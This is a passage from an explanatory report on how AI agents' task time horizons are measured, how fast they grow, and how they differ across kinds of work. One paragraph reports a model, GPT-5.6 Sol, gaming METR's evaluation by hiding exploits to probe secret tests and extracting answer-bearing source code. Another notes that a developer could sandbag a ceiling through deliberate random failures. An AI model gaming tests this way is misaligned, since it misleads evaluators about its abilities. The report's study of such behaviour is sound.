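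Zhao's proof, published in November 2026, weakens the case for a falling failure rate. It shows that a horizon curve alone cannot establish that risk falls within a task, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose that at every length, half the tasks are hard, with an agent half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours. The agent succeeds at about 72% of one-hour tasks. A constant failure rate for the whole set would predict 4% success at ten hours, but the true figure is 25%, because the agent still succeeds at half the easy tasks. The combined curve looks as if risk falls over time, although it is constant on every task. When Zhao simulated agents with constant failure rates and varied tasks, a Weibull fit gave a k of 0.53, even lower than Ord's typical value for real AI systems.

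The same argument applies to the human curve. The difference between 0.37 and 0.6 may reflect a wider spread of ability among the people tested rather than a special talent for recovering from errors. Ord suspected such a spread in the human data in 2025.

Repeated attempts at the same task provide information that the curve doesn't. An agent that succeeds with probability p on tasks of a given length would succeed on two attempts at the same task with probability p² if the tasks were all equally hard, but with probability p if it always solved some and never solved the others. Zhao used how often runs agreed to estimate how the risk of failure changes during a task, and found no clear evidence that it falls for any model. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the estimates suggested that the risk rises, as one would expect if errors compound.

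That second result depends on assumptions that METR's data can't verify, and it disappeared in the newer data when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. It could also just mean that difficulty for AI rises faster than human time does. Settling the question would require testing agents on the same task at several lengths.

### What an average of 50% hides

Near its horizon, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks and never solved another third, so it was far from having an even chance on every task. If it had an even chance on each of the remaining tasks, its chance of solving a randomly chosen task four times in a row would be about 35%, compared with 6% if it had an even chance on all of them. With ten attempts at each task, it would solve about two thirds of the tasks at least once, whereas with an even chance on every task it would solve almost all of them.

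This pattern is common across METR's data. Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent.

One way to define reliability is therefore to require several successes in a row. Zhao also reports results from Alfredo Merlet Echavarría (2026), who estimated the task length at which a system has a 50% chance of succeeding on four runs out of four. On average across models, this horizon was 2.33 times shorter than the single-run 50% horizon in METR's original suite and 2.39 times shorter in version 1.1. For a system with a single-run horizon of 137 minutes, the four-run horizon would be just under an hour. Under Ord's half-life model with equally hard tasks, it would be 34 minutes, a quarter of the single-run horizon. The four-run horizon is easier to measure than a 99% horizon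 because testers can count streaks of four directly instead of extending a curve into a region with no data.

Agents may fail more often in real use than in METR's repeated runs. The Princeton paper *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) tested agents on general assistance and simulated customer service, running each task five times, rewording the instructions and introducing faults into the agents' tools. Over 18 months of model releases, accuracy improved substantially but reliability only modestly. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. A horizon based on identical instructions and working tools leaves out some of these failures.

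The differences between tasks also make "80% success" ambiguous. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, notes that it can mean an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty for its length, or an 80% average over all tasks of that length, including the unusually hard ones. At 50%, both definitions give the same horizon, because in Moss's model the hard tasks lower the average as much as the easy ones raise it. At 80%, the hard tasks lower the average more than the easy ones can raise it, and the two horizons differ by roughly a factor of ten. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, Moss gets 21 minutes on the first definition and 0.8 minutes on the second. METR's published figure was 15 minutes.

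Moss thinks the second figure is the relevant one for anyone giving an AI system a random task, and he at first concluded that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. METR's researchers objected that their curve is fitted to runs on all the tasks, including the hard ones, so it is already closer to the second definition. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as the published ones. He suspected that Moss's model treats errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. Moss accepted that he had misdescribed METR's method, but not that it yields the second definition. The distinction is sound, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how one handles untimed tasks.

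### Which rate a ceiling should use

In ordinary work, being reliable usually means having a high success rate. According to METR's note on limitations, some tasks are not worth automating below 98% success, because mistakes are costly and hard to spot. Long projects also need each stage to be highly reliable. A system with a 50% chance of success on each of ten tasks completes all ten about once in a thousand attempts, while one with a 99% chance on each does so about 90% of the time. If the main fear is that AI will run whole research programmes without people, a limit based on 80% or 99% success fits that danger better, since a limit based on 50% might stop systems that are still far from being able to do this.

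An attacker can tolerate a much lower rate. Someone trying to break into computer networks may need only one success, and a hundred independent attempts with a 1% chance each give a 63% chance of at least one. Lewis (2026) makes a similar point about scientific breakthroughs in *General capability*, where any success rate would be transformative and a higher one is a bonus. A 99% horizon would be a poor guide to these risks because, on METR's curve, a system that is 99% reliable only on half-minute tasks still has a 10% chance of completing a 34-hour task.

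Treating an attacker's attempts as independent somewhat overstates the chance that one will succeed. If a system never solves a third of the tasks near its horizon, running it again won't help with those, and failed attempts may alert the defenders. But an attacker can switch targets or change the instructions and the scaffold, so six failures in METR's tests don't prove that a system can't do a task.

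The two sides disagree mainly about whether someone can easily tell success from failure. Someone can test a stolen password by trying it, and a computer can check a formal proof, so a system that succeeds at such tasks one time in ten is valuable. If checking an answer takes as long as producing it, even a 90% success rate may be too low. AI research involves both kinds of work. An agent can try hundreds of changes to a training program and keep whichever scores best, but it can't so easily test whether it has chosen the right question.

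A limit based on a very high success rate would also be easy to game. A developer could make a system fail at random on 2% of all tasks, which would reduce its 99% horizon to zero while barely changing its 50% horizon. Customers would notice little difference, and the system would be almost as dangerous as before.

Choosing between a 50% and an 80% success rate may matter less than it seems. METR predicted held-out results better when it fitted every AI system's curve with the same slope than when it fitted a separate slope to each. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this on most of their measures. With a common slope, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every system. At GPT-5's original slope, a limit of eight hours at 50% would equal a limit of 88 minutes at 80%. The rate still has to be stated, partly because company figures such as those Naam compared use 80%, but a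 stricter rate would pick out the same dangerous systems if the time limit were adjusted to match.

A 50% success rate is the better basis for a ceiling because testers can estimate it most accurately. Legislators worried about occasional success can lower the limit on hours instead. For example, to keep the chance of success on a 34-hour task below one in ten, they could set the limit at a 50% horizon of two and a quarter hours. This assumes that each later system's success rate falls with task length as steeply as GPT-5's. Version 1.1 of METR's suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so testers could not check the prediction there. They could reduce the guesswork by also publishing how many long tasks each system solved at least once in its six runs.

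## How fast horizons have grown, and how exact the figures are

The longest time horizon METR has measured rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about five hours in late 2025 and about a working week in late 2026. Nguyen and Fithian write that the chart of this rise helped prompt calls for a slowdown, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders, before the idea became front-page news in the summer of 2026. But the chart is much better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of how long a task any one system can do.

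### Seven years of measurements

The table gives METR's estimates of the 50% horizon for some of the leading models, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | Year | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 9 seconds | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 36 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 5.4 minutes (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 minutes (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 56 minutes (28–94) | 60 minutes (32–106) |
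| o3 | 2025 | 94 minutes (48–165) | 121 minutes (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 138 minutes (68–281) | 214 minutes (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 289 minutes (110–1,268) | 320 minutes (170–729) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | – | about 12 hours (5.3–66) |

METR didn't rerun the three oldest models on version 1.1, because they would have needed major changes to the scaffold. It first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours, then lowered the estimate to about 12 in March 2026, when it corrected the penalty term in its curve fitting. The other version 1.1 figures in the table date from January, before that correction.

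METR obtains the intervals by bootstrapping. Many times over, a program draws task families, tasks and runs at random from METR's data, with repeats allowed, and refits the curve. The interval covers the middle 95% of the results. It shows how far an estimate might move if METR had used a different set of similar tasks, but it doesn't allow for errors in the human times. Because every model faces the same tasks, a different set would tend to move all the estimates together, so it may still be clear which of two models ranks higher even when their intervals overlap.

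The intervals are widest for the strongest models. In version 1.0, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate. The extra long tasks in version 1.1 brought that down to 2.3 times. But for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, the upper limit was 5.5 times the estimate. Cotra reports that the suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Estimating the task length at which a model's success rate drops to one half requires tasks that the model fails fairly often, and the suite had too few of these for Opus 4.6.

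METR noted in February that most of the suite's original tasks had taken contractors eight hours or less. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart with a time horizon of 16 hours or more, beyond the range it considered reliable.

Cheating then made the measurements harder still. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such runs. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, but the model might have been able to do some of that work honestly, so counting them as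 failures could understate its ability.

Kinniment and colleagues extended the measure's range in November with version 2 of the suite. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing the news site The Information, that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. A 40-hour week is a little over three times the estimate for Opus 4.6. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so the figure is no more precise than "about a working week".

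The record also has gaps. METR tests only some of the leading models and publishes horizons only for public models. In August 2026 it had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. It warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable systems.

### The doubling time

If horizons grow exponentially, the longest horizon H at a time *d* after some starting date is

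H(*d*) = H₀ × 2^(*d*/D)

where H₀ is the horizon on the starting date and D is the doubling time. Plotted on a logarithmic scale, this is a straight line, and a shorter doubling time makes it steeper. The estimate of D depends a good deal on where the line starts:

| Models included | Task suite | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | Version 1.0 | 196 days (162–223) | 3.6 times |
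| Since 2023 | Version 1.0 | 165 days (129–211) | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023 | Version 1.1 | 131 days (107–161) | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | Version 1.0 | 109 days | 10 times |
| Since 2024 | Version 1.1 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | Version 2 | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

METR usually summarizes the trend from 2019 to early 2025 as a doubling every seven months. Growth since 2024 has been about twice as fast. Faisal reports the latest doubling time as 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days. That is a little longer than the 89 days METR had estimated for models since 2024, so the newest data confirm the faster pace but show no further speed-up.

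Part of the difference between versions 1.0 and 1.1 comes from the tasks. Between the same two models, GPT-4 in March 2023 and Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the time horizon doubled 5.7 times by the version 1.0 figures, or once every 5.6 months, and 6.5 times by the version 1.1 figures, or once every 4.9 months. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them.

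Doubling times estimated over short periods are unstable. In August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 135 days for 2025 and 185 days for 2024. Five months later, using the same version of the suite, METR estimated 109 days for the two years combined. A few new models were enough to change the estimate. Version 1.1 included only 11 models that were the best available when they were released, and a trend line fitted to just the last year or two uses even fewer.

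### Why growth sped up

The most common explanation is reinforcement learning. From 2024, AI companies gave their models much more practice on tasks that a program can score. METR's tasks are of this kind, so the benefit should appear early in METR's results. Companies also began letting models use more computing power while working on a problem.

Greenblatt had thought there were fairly good arguments that larger reinforcement learning runs would produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. He concluded that progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps. Reinforcement learning may therefore have sped up the growth in horizons.

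If this explanation is right, growth should eventually slow. A company can multiply its spending on reinforcement learning several times while that spending is small, but not once it takes up much of the computing budget. Until 2024, horizons and training compute both grew by a factor of three or four a year, but horizons have grown faster than compute since then. After two years, doubling every three and a half months makes horizons about ten times longer than doubling every seven months would. Models would keep that gain even if growth returned to the old pace, which it had not done by November 2026.

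The broader Epoch Capabilities Index also began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024, so METR's choice of tasks is unlikely to account for the whole speed-up.

Another possible cause is AI's own work on AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate is that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the increase.

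Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR offered no decisive evidence of the cause.

The result also concerns Anthropic's own capability index, not time horizons. Horizons were already rising faster between March 2024 and October 2025, the period METR used as its baseline, so an acceleration that began afterwards can't explain that speed-up. The doubling time for horizons also hasn't halved since October 2025. Research by AI may be keeping the pace high while other sources of growth weaken, but we can't tell from the published figures.

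### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

On January 14, 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Opus 4.5, Cotra published a forecast for the end of the year. Growth at the rate of 2019 to 2025 would have brought the horizon to a little under 20 hours by December. Cotra allowed that the recent, faster rate might continue, and settled on a median of 24 hours. She put a 20% chance on a figure below about 15 hours and 20% on one above about 40.

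Then METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. On March 5 Cotra withdrew the forecast, writing that it was no longer very plausible that AI agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. She didn't take the 12 hours literally, given the wide interval, but the model's success on so many of the longest tasks persuaded her. She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

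A working week of about 40 hours falls at the top of her January range and well short of her March guess. At 3.6 months per doubling, a horizon needs almost five months to grow from 40 hours to 100. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025, the doubling times available that January would have given these predictions for November 2026:

| Doubling time used | Predicted horizon a year later |
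|---|---|
| 196 days (since 2019) | 19 hours |
| 131 days (since 2023, version 1.1) | 37 hours |
| 89 days (since 2024, version 1.1) | 93 hours |

The middle line came closest. Cotra's January median was too near the long-run trend, while her March guess was close to the steepest line's prediction. This doesn't establish 131 days as the true figure, because the November measurement comes from a different suite, and an error in the human times alone could be as large as the factor of 2.3 between 40 hours and 93 hours.

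### Errors in level and errors in slope

METR treats each task's human time as exact. ErnestScribbler tested the effect of this assumption in a reanalysis published on November 29, 2026, by including the uncertainty in the human times when estimating the horizons and doubling times.

Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, so a figure of 3.6 months might become 3.3 or 3.9. The horizons were much less certain. Random uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%, because errors on different tasks partly cancel. But if METR's recorded times were all too long or all too short by as much as one person typically differs from another, the errors wouldn't cancel, and every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours could then be as short as five hours or as long as 28.

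A little algebra explains why the slope survives. Suppose every human time is wrong by the same factor *c*. Each horizon then becomes *c* × H, and on the logarithmic chart

log₂(*c* × H) = log₂ H + log₂ *c*

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor *c* moves every point on a logarithmic plot by the same distance, so the slope of the line and the doubling time D stay the same. The error does change the date at which AI reaches a given horizon, by D × log₂ *c*. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 shifts that date by a little over four months, and the 28% to 47% correction for people's failed attempts shifts it by between five weeks and two months. These errors are modest when estimating how fast AI is advancing, but large when judging whether a particular model can do a day's work.

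The slope is less reliable if the error varies with task length. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest baseliners. Typical experts would then need longer for those tasks than METR recorded. Recent models' horizons depend most on long tasks, so the estimates for those models would be too low, and growth would be faster than it looks. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this with the public data and has asked METR for the information needed.

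Estimated times could cause an error in the other direction. METR relied on them for most of its longest tasks, and experts may guess too high for work that nobody has timed. As a rough illustration, suppose this doubled Opus 4.5's measured horizon, while GPT-4's was correct. The true doubling time between the two models would then be 5.8 months instead of 4.9. No published result shows whether the estimates are too high, too low or accurate.

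The figure of "less than 10%" doesn't include error from the choice of tasks. The move from version 1.0 to version 1.1 shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth. The doubling time since 2019 barely changed, but this is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because METR reused the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and those three points strongly affect the slope of a line that begins in 2019.

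### Equal multiples are not equal steps

Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so equal distances on METR's chart do not represent equal gains in ability.

They give each AI system *j* an ability α and each task *i* a difficulty θ. The probability *p* that the system solves the task follows

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α*ⱼ* − β × θ*ᵢ*

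where β is a constant shared by all the systems. A task's difficulty is a smooth function of the logarithm of its human time, plus a random amount for the task and another for its family.

Where the function is nearly flat, a small gain in ability produces a large gain in time horizon. In Nguyen and Fithian's fit, an AI system with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly more likely than one with a four-minute horizon to solve a task of any given length. Their method changed the estimates most for six systems, mainly from the GPT-4 era, with horizons between two and 15 minutes, and it moved some of those estimates outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, it gave almost the same success curves as METR's method.

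They then plotted ability itself against release date. After rescaling, the abilities were almost identical to METR's published horizons, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match. METR's straight-line assumption therefore produces numbers that follow general ability on the suite very closely, even in the stretch where they are poor estimates of minutes. If the faster growth since 2024 were only an effect of the flat stretch, it would disappear on the ability scale, but the close match implies that it remains.

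Nobody has shown that difficulty keeps rising in a straight line beyond the 30-hour limit of version 1.1. Nguyen and Fithian consider another flat stretch, or an unusually steep one, quite plausible. Horizons could then jump from days to months, or stall, even if ability kept rising at the same rate.

Cotra suspects that months-long projects are bundles of shorter tasks. If so, they may be little harder for AI than a task of a week or two, which is a reason to expect a leap in horizons. A large team and one person would need similar amounts of time for tasks of up to about 20 hours, but beyond that one person's time may grow much faster than the team's. Horizons measured in one person's hours would then start to rise faster than exponentially, even if the pace of AI research did not change.

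### Objections to the trend as a whole

Critics have also questioned whether the chart measures anything worth extrapolating. Nguyen and Fithian cite, among others, Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR Graph* and Gregory Lewis's *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, both from 2026. They write that many critiques concern whether the tasks resemble real work, whether a single number can describe an AI system's ability, or whether human time means the same thing from one task to the next. They assume favourable answers to all of these questions, so their paper supports the trend only if those answers are right.

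The objection about human time weakens the individual horizon figures more than the trend. METR accepts that its recorded times are probably longer than the tasks would take someone in an ordinary job, but horizons rose by a factor of about 200, from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Errors in the human times could explain most of that rise only if they were far larger than the differences between skilled people and grew steadily with task length.

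Lewis's title raises a harder problem, which is that whether progress looks explosive depends on the vertical axis. Plotted in hours, the record curves sharply upwards. On Nguyen and Fithian's ability scale, which is close to the logarithm of the hours, the same results lie near a straight line, with a somewhat steeper slope since 2024. Both descriptions fit the data. Concluding from the curve in hours that AI's usefulness or danger is growing exponentially would also require evidence that doing a task twice as long is twice as useful or twice as dangerous, which the chart does not provide. The ability scale avoids this problem only because it has no unit that an outsider could interpret.

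METR agrees that the tasks are cleaner than most paid jobs, but replies that horizons in other fields have also grown exponentially, though from very different levels. Naam also disputes the growth rate, because OpenAI's figures for its own work rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than projections from METR's chart implied.

The shape of the curve is also open to dispute. Kwa and colleagues found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a definite date. METR has seen no sign of growth levelling off, but it notes that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny changes in the data give very different estimates of where the curve would flatten. The measurements so far therefore can't rule out a plateau. Moss goes further, arguing that METR's data aren't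 enough to distinguish between the possible trajectories at all.

Even if growth stays exponential, a forecast just one year ahead depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. If the horizon is 40 hours in November 2026, a year later it would be about 130 hours with a doubling time of seven months, and about 400 hours with a doubling time of 3.6 months.

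## Horizons in different kinds of work

Faisal reports a time horizon of about a working week for the leading systems of late 2026, measured on a suite of mostly software tasks. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. One system could then have a horizon of days in one job and minutes in another, so a ceiling in hours also has to specify the kind of work.

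### From contest mathematics to driving

The broadest comparison comes from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Instead of running new tests, the researchers chose nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many leading models and offered some way to estimate how long people take. They fitted the same S-shaped curve as for software, with an allowance for guessing on multiple-choice questions:

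p(t) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here c is the chance of guessing correctly, which is one quarter for a four-option question and zero when the model has to write its own answer. A model would therefore score 62.5%, not 50%, on four-option questions exactly as long as its horizon.

For many benchmarks, each model has only one published score, which isn't enough to determine both the horizon h and the slope b. METR therefore assumed the average slope from its software suite, at which each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, and searched for the horizon that would produce the published score. The resulting estimate can be badly wrong when the horizon is far from the typical length of the benchmark's tasks.

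The human times were also much rougher than those in the software suite:

| Kind of work | Source of the human times |
|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | Two experts' times for each question |
| Contest mathematics | A researcher's own attempts, and estimates from an exam's three-hour limit |
| Competitive programming | A researcher's typical practice times: 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems |
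| Repairs to real software | OpenAI's estimates for an engineer who knows the code |
| Using a desktop computer | Lengths of recorded demonstrations |
| Driving a Tesla | Distance, at an assumed 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways |

On some of these benchmarks, METR also counted people's failed attempts, which it ignores in the main suite. It defined human time as the total time people would spend if they tried a task one after another until somebody succeeded. If failed and successful attempts take equally long, this is the time for one attempt divided by the success rate. People succeeded at 72% of the desktop tasks, so the correction raised the human time for those tasks by 38%.

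By early 2025, the best models had horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes in software, contest mathematics and science questions. These horizons were doubling every two to six months, and METR's own suite was in the middle of the group. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. At a doubling time of about four months, a fiftyfold gap amounts to a delay of about two years. The horizon of Tesla's driving software doubled only about every 20 months. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the necessary data. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

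The method fails when longer tasks aren't harder. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from that small decline would give it a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but only because a question about a long film can be as simple as one about a short clip. Price was also a poor guide to the difficulty of freelance programming jobs, since it had no significant correlation with whether OpenAI's o1 could do them. In such cases METR recommends reporting a plain percentage.

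The study may also make progress outside software look faster and more uniform than it is. Benchmarks are cheap to run and score, so developers can easily train models on similar tasks, and researchers may prefer to build benchmarks for skills that are about to improve. None of the nine benchmarks covers the main skills of management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

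### Long jobs at a computer

The desktop tasks in METR's comparison took people about two minutes each. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) introduces a harder test of 108 tasks, which take people a median of about 1.6 hours. In one task, an AI agent has to claim expenses through an old web portal. It must follow a tutorial, find the right amount among messy receipts, compare it with email and bank records, respond to a message that arrives midway, and ask the user about an inconsistency.

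Claude Opus 4.8, the best system tested, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% of the available partial credit. GPT-5.5 levelled off near 13%. Completion rates fell towards zero on the longest tasks. Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on the earlier, shorter test, which alone would make AI seem close to mastering desktop work.

If every task had its test's median length, one METR-style curve would pass through both scores, with a horizon of about 17 minutes and a slope b of 0.77. That slope is close to GPT-5's on software, so human time may predict difficulty about as well for desktop tasks as for programming. But Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, had a software horizon of about 12 hours, about 40 times longer. Desktop horizons have grown a great deal since early 2025 but have not caught up with software horizons.

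But agents now fail for different reasons. In the original OSWorld study, more than 75% of the failures examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks. On the new test, agents mostly handle single actions well but lose track of the whole task. They forget constraints, miss new information, guess instead of asking, and spend less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their mistakes. *OSWORLD 2.0* also reports that tasks people consider easy often remain hard for agents, so a longer time horizon on software tasks only partly carries over to this kind of work.

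### Work that a program cannot score

In their original study, Kwa and colleagues rated tasks on 16 features that make real work messy. They estimated that writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15 of these features. On the HCAST software tasks, AI success was about eight percentage points lower for each extra feature than task length alone would predict. AI improved at similar rates on tidier and messier tasks, which suggests that messiness shortens horizons without necessarily slowing their growth. However, few of the tasks were very messy.

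Automatic tests also accept work that people would reject. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real open-source software. The maintainers objected to poor code quality and code that broke their projects' conventions. METR also found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

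When reviewers reject solutions that pass automatic tests, the time horizon can change far more than the score. If reviewers rejected half of the passing solutions at every task length, the system's success rate after review could never exceed 50%, and its 50% horizon would be zero even if its horizon on automatic tests was 12 hours. In practice, reviewers probably reject a smaller share of the shortest work, and a maintainer may be able to fix a rejected change in minutes. Reviewers also reject some code written by people, so a fair comparison would have the same reviewers judge human and AI code without knowing who or what wrote it.

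Some work has no automatic test. In METR's November 2026 tests of judgement, its employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. "Useful" is a demanding standard, and the result would be more informative if we knew how many human-designed evaluations meet it.

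*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured a narrower kind of judgement. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research, asked experienced researchers to score them, and let the researchers discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. They kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers held strong views. They estimated that a human researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and chance would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, the model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so it may be hardly better than chance.

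Comparing two research proposals is also a short task, presumably taking an expert well under an hour. For a system with a 40-hour software horizon and a slope of 0.8, METR's curve predicts 97% success on half-hour tasks. Fable 5 falls far short of that when comparing proposals, so the length of the task can't explain the difficulty. A horizon measured on software is therefore little guide to this skill, and adding longer software tasks to the suite wouldn't help.

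AI judgement is uneven too. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026), the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Hall and Myers also mention broader analyses in which AI's "experimental research taste" has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. An AI system may therefore be good at choosing the next experiment in a project but poor at judging which project is worth starting.

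People disagree about how long this gap will last. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply when the value of a decision becomes clear only months later. If progress depends mainly on rewards that a program can assign, AI could have very long time horizons on software tasks and still lack judgement. But skills learned on checkable work may carry over to other work, and people's preferences can serve as an imperfect reward. The available tests can't settle the question because they compare models with people at a single moment.

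### Inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can measure success on the work their own staff hand to AI agents, which is closer to ordinary employment than any benchmark. OpenAI did this in November 2026 in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main results, which count only tasks that agents finished without anyone stepping in:

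| Human time for the task | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates are enough for a rough horizon. If the tasks in each row cluster around the geometric middle of the range, METR's curve gives these figures:

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

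The 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is not far from METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months. The 80% horizon rose by only 30%, because the agents improved proportionally more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. However, the data contain no success rates above 46%, so both 80% horizons are extrapolations.

OpenAI's staff also changed which tasks they delegated, a problem that a fixed task suite avoids. They may have learned to choose tasks that suit the agents, which would exaggerate the improvement, or trusted better agents with harder tasks, which would hide some of it.

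Results also vary widely within the company. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). If both kinds of task took people equally long, the two horizons would differ by a factor of roughly 20 to 40, nearly as large as the gap between desktop work and software.

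Naam based his ratios of 33 and 41 on OpenAI's figures and those in Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. METR hadn't published horizons for all the relevant models, so he used benchmark estimates converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ratios imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google, compared with benchmark estimates of a little over six hours for the same companies' models. Naam also gives ratios of 133 and 177, which compare the companies' figures with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the whole AI frontier on September 1.

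One reply Naam lists is that the ECI might not be the ideal measure, but the conversion seems reasonable for OpenAI's own models. If the 50% horizon is about 5.5 times the 80% horizon, as METR first estimated for GPT-5, then 6.5 hours at 80% corresponds to about 36 hours at 50%, close to the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra. The same calculation converts 26.7 hours to 146 hours, well beyond the figure reported in November. The ratios of 33 and 41 are therefore more believable than those of 133 and 177.

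Anthropic might also be far ahead of its rivals. This could explain the larger ratios, which compare OpenAI and Google with the best system from any company. It wouldn't explain the smaller ones, because those compare each company's results with estimates for its own models. Anthropic hasn't released comparable data. It estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, but "led" means that Claude completed most of a task under human supervision, and some of the ratings came from Claude itself.

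The remaining reply concerns impossible tasks. An employee may ask an agent to fix a fault that doesn't exist or to use a file it can't open, and such requests put an upper limit on the success rate. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would only just reach 80%. Removing impossible tasks from OpenAI's October results would change the estimated horizons as follows:

| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
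|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 3.0 hours | 26 minutes |
| 20% | 4.1 hours | 44 minutes |

Even if a fifth of the tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon would be less than three times longer, so this accounts for only a small part of a 33-fold gap.

A larger part of the gap may come from whose time the companies counted. METR times people who are new to a task, and newcomers to its own software took five to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI counted the hours of researchers who know its code, the same job would have a much shorter human time on OpenAI's scale than on METR's. Dividing the 33-fold gap by those factors leaves a gap of about two- to sevenfold, which untidy instructions and stricter standards could plausibly explain. METR and the companies may therefore be measuring similar abilities but using the times of workers with different levels of experience.

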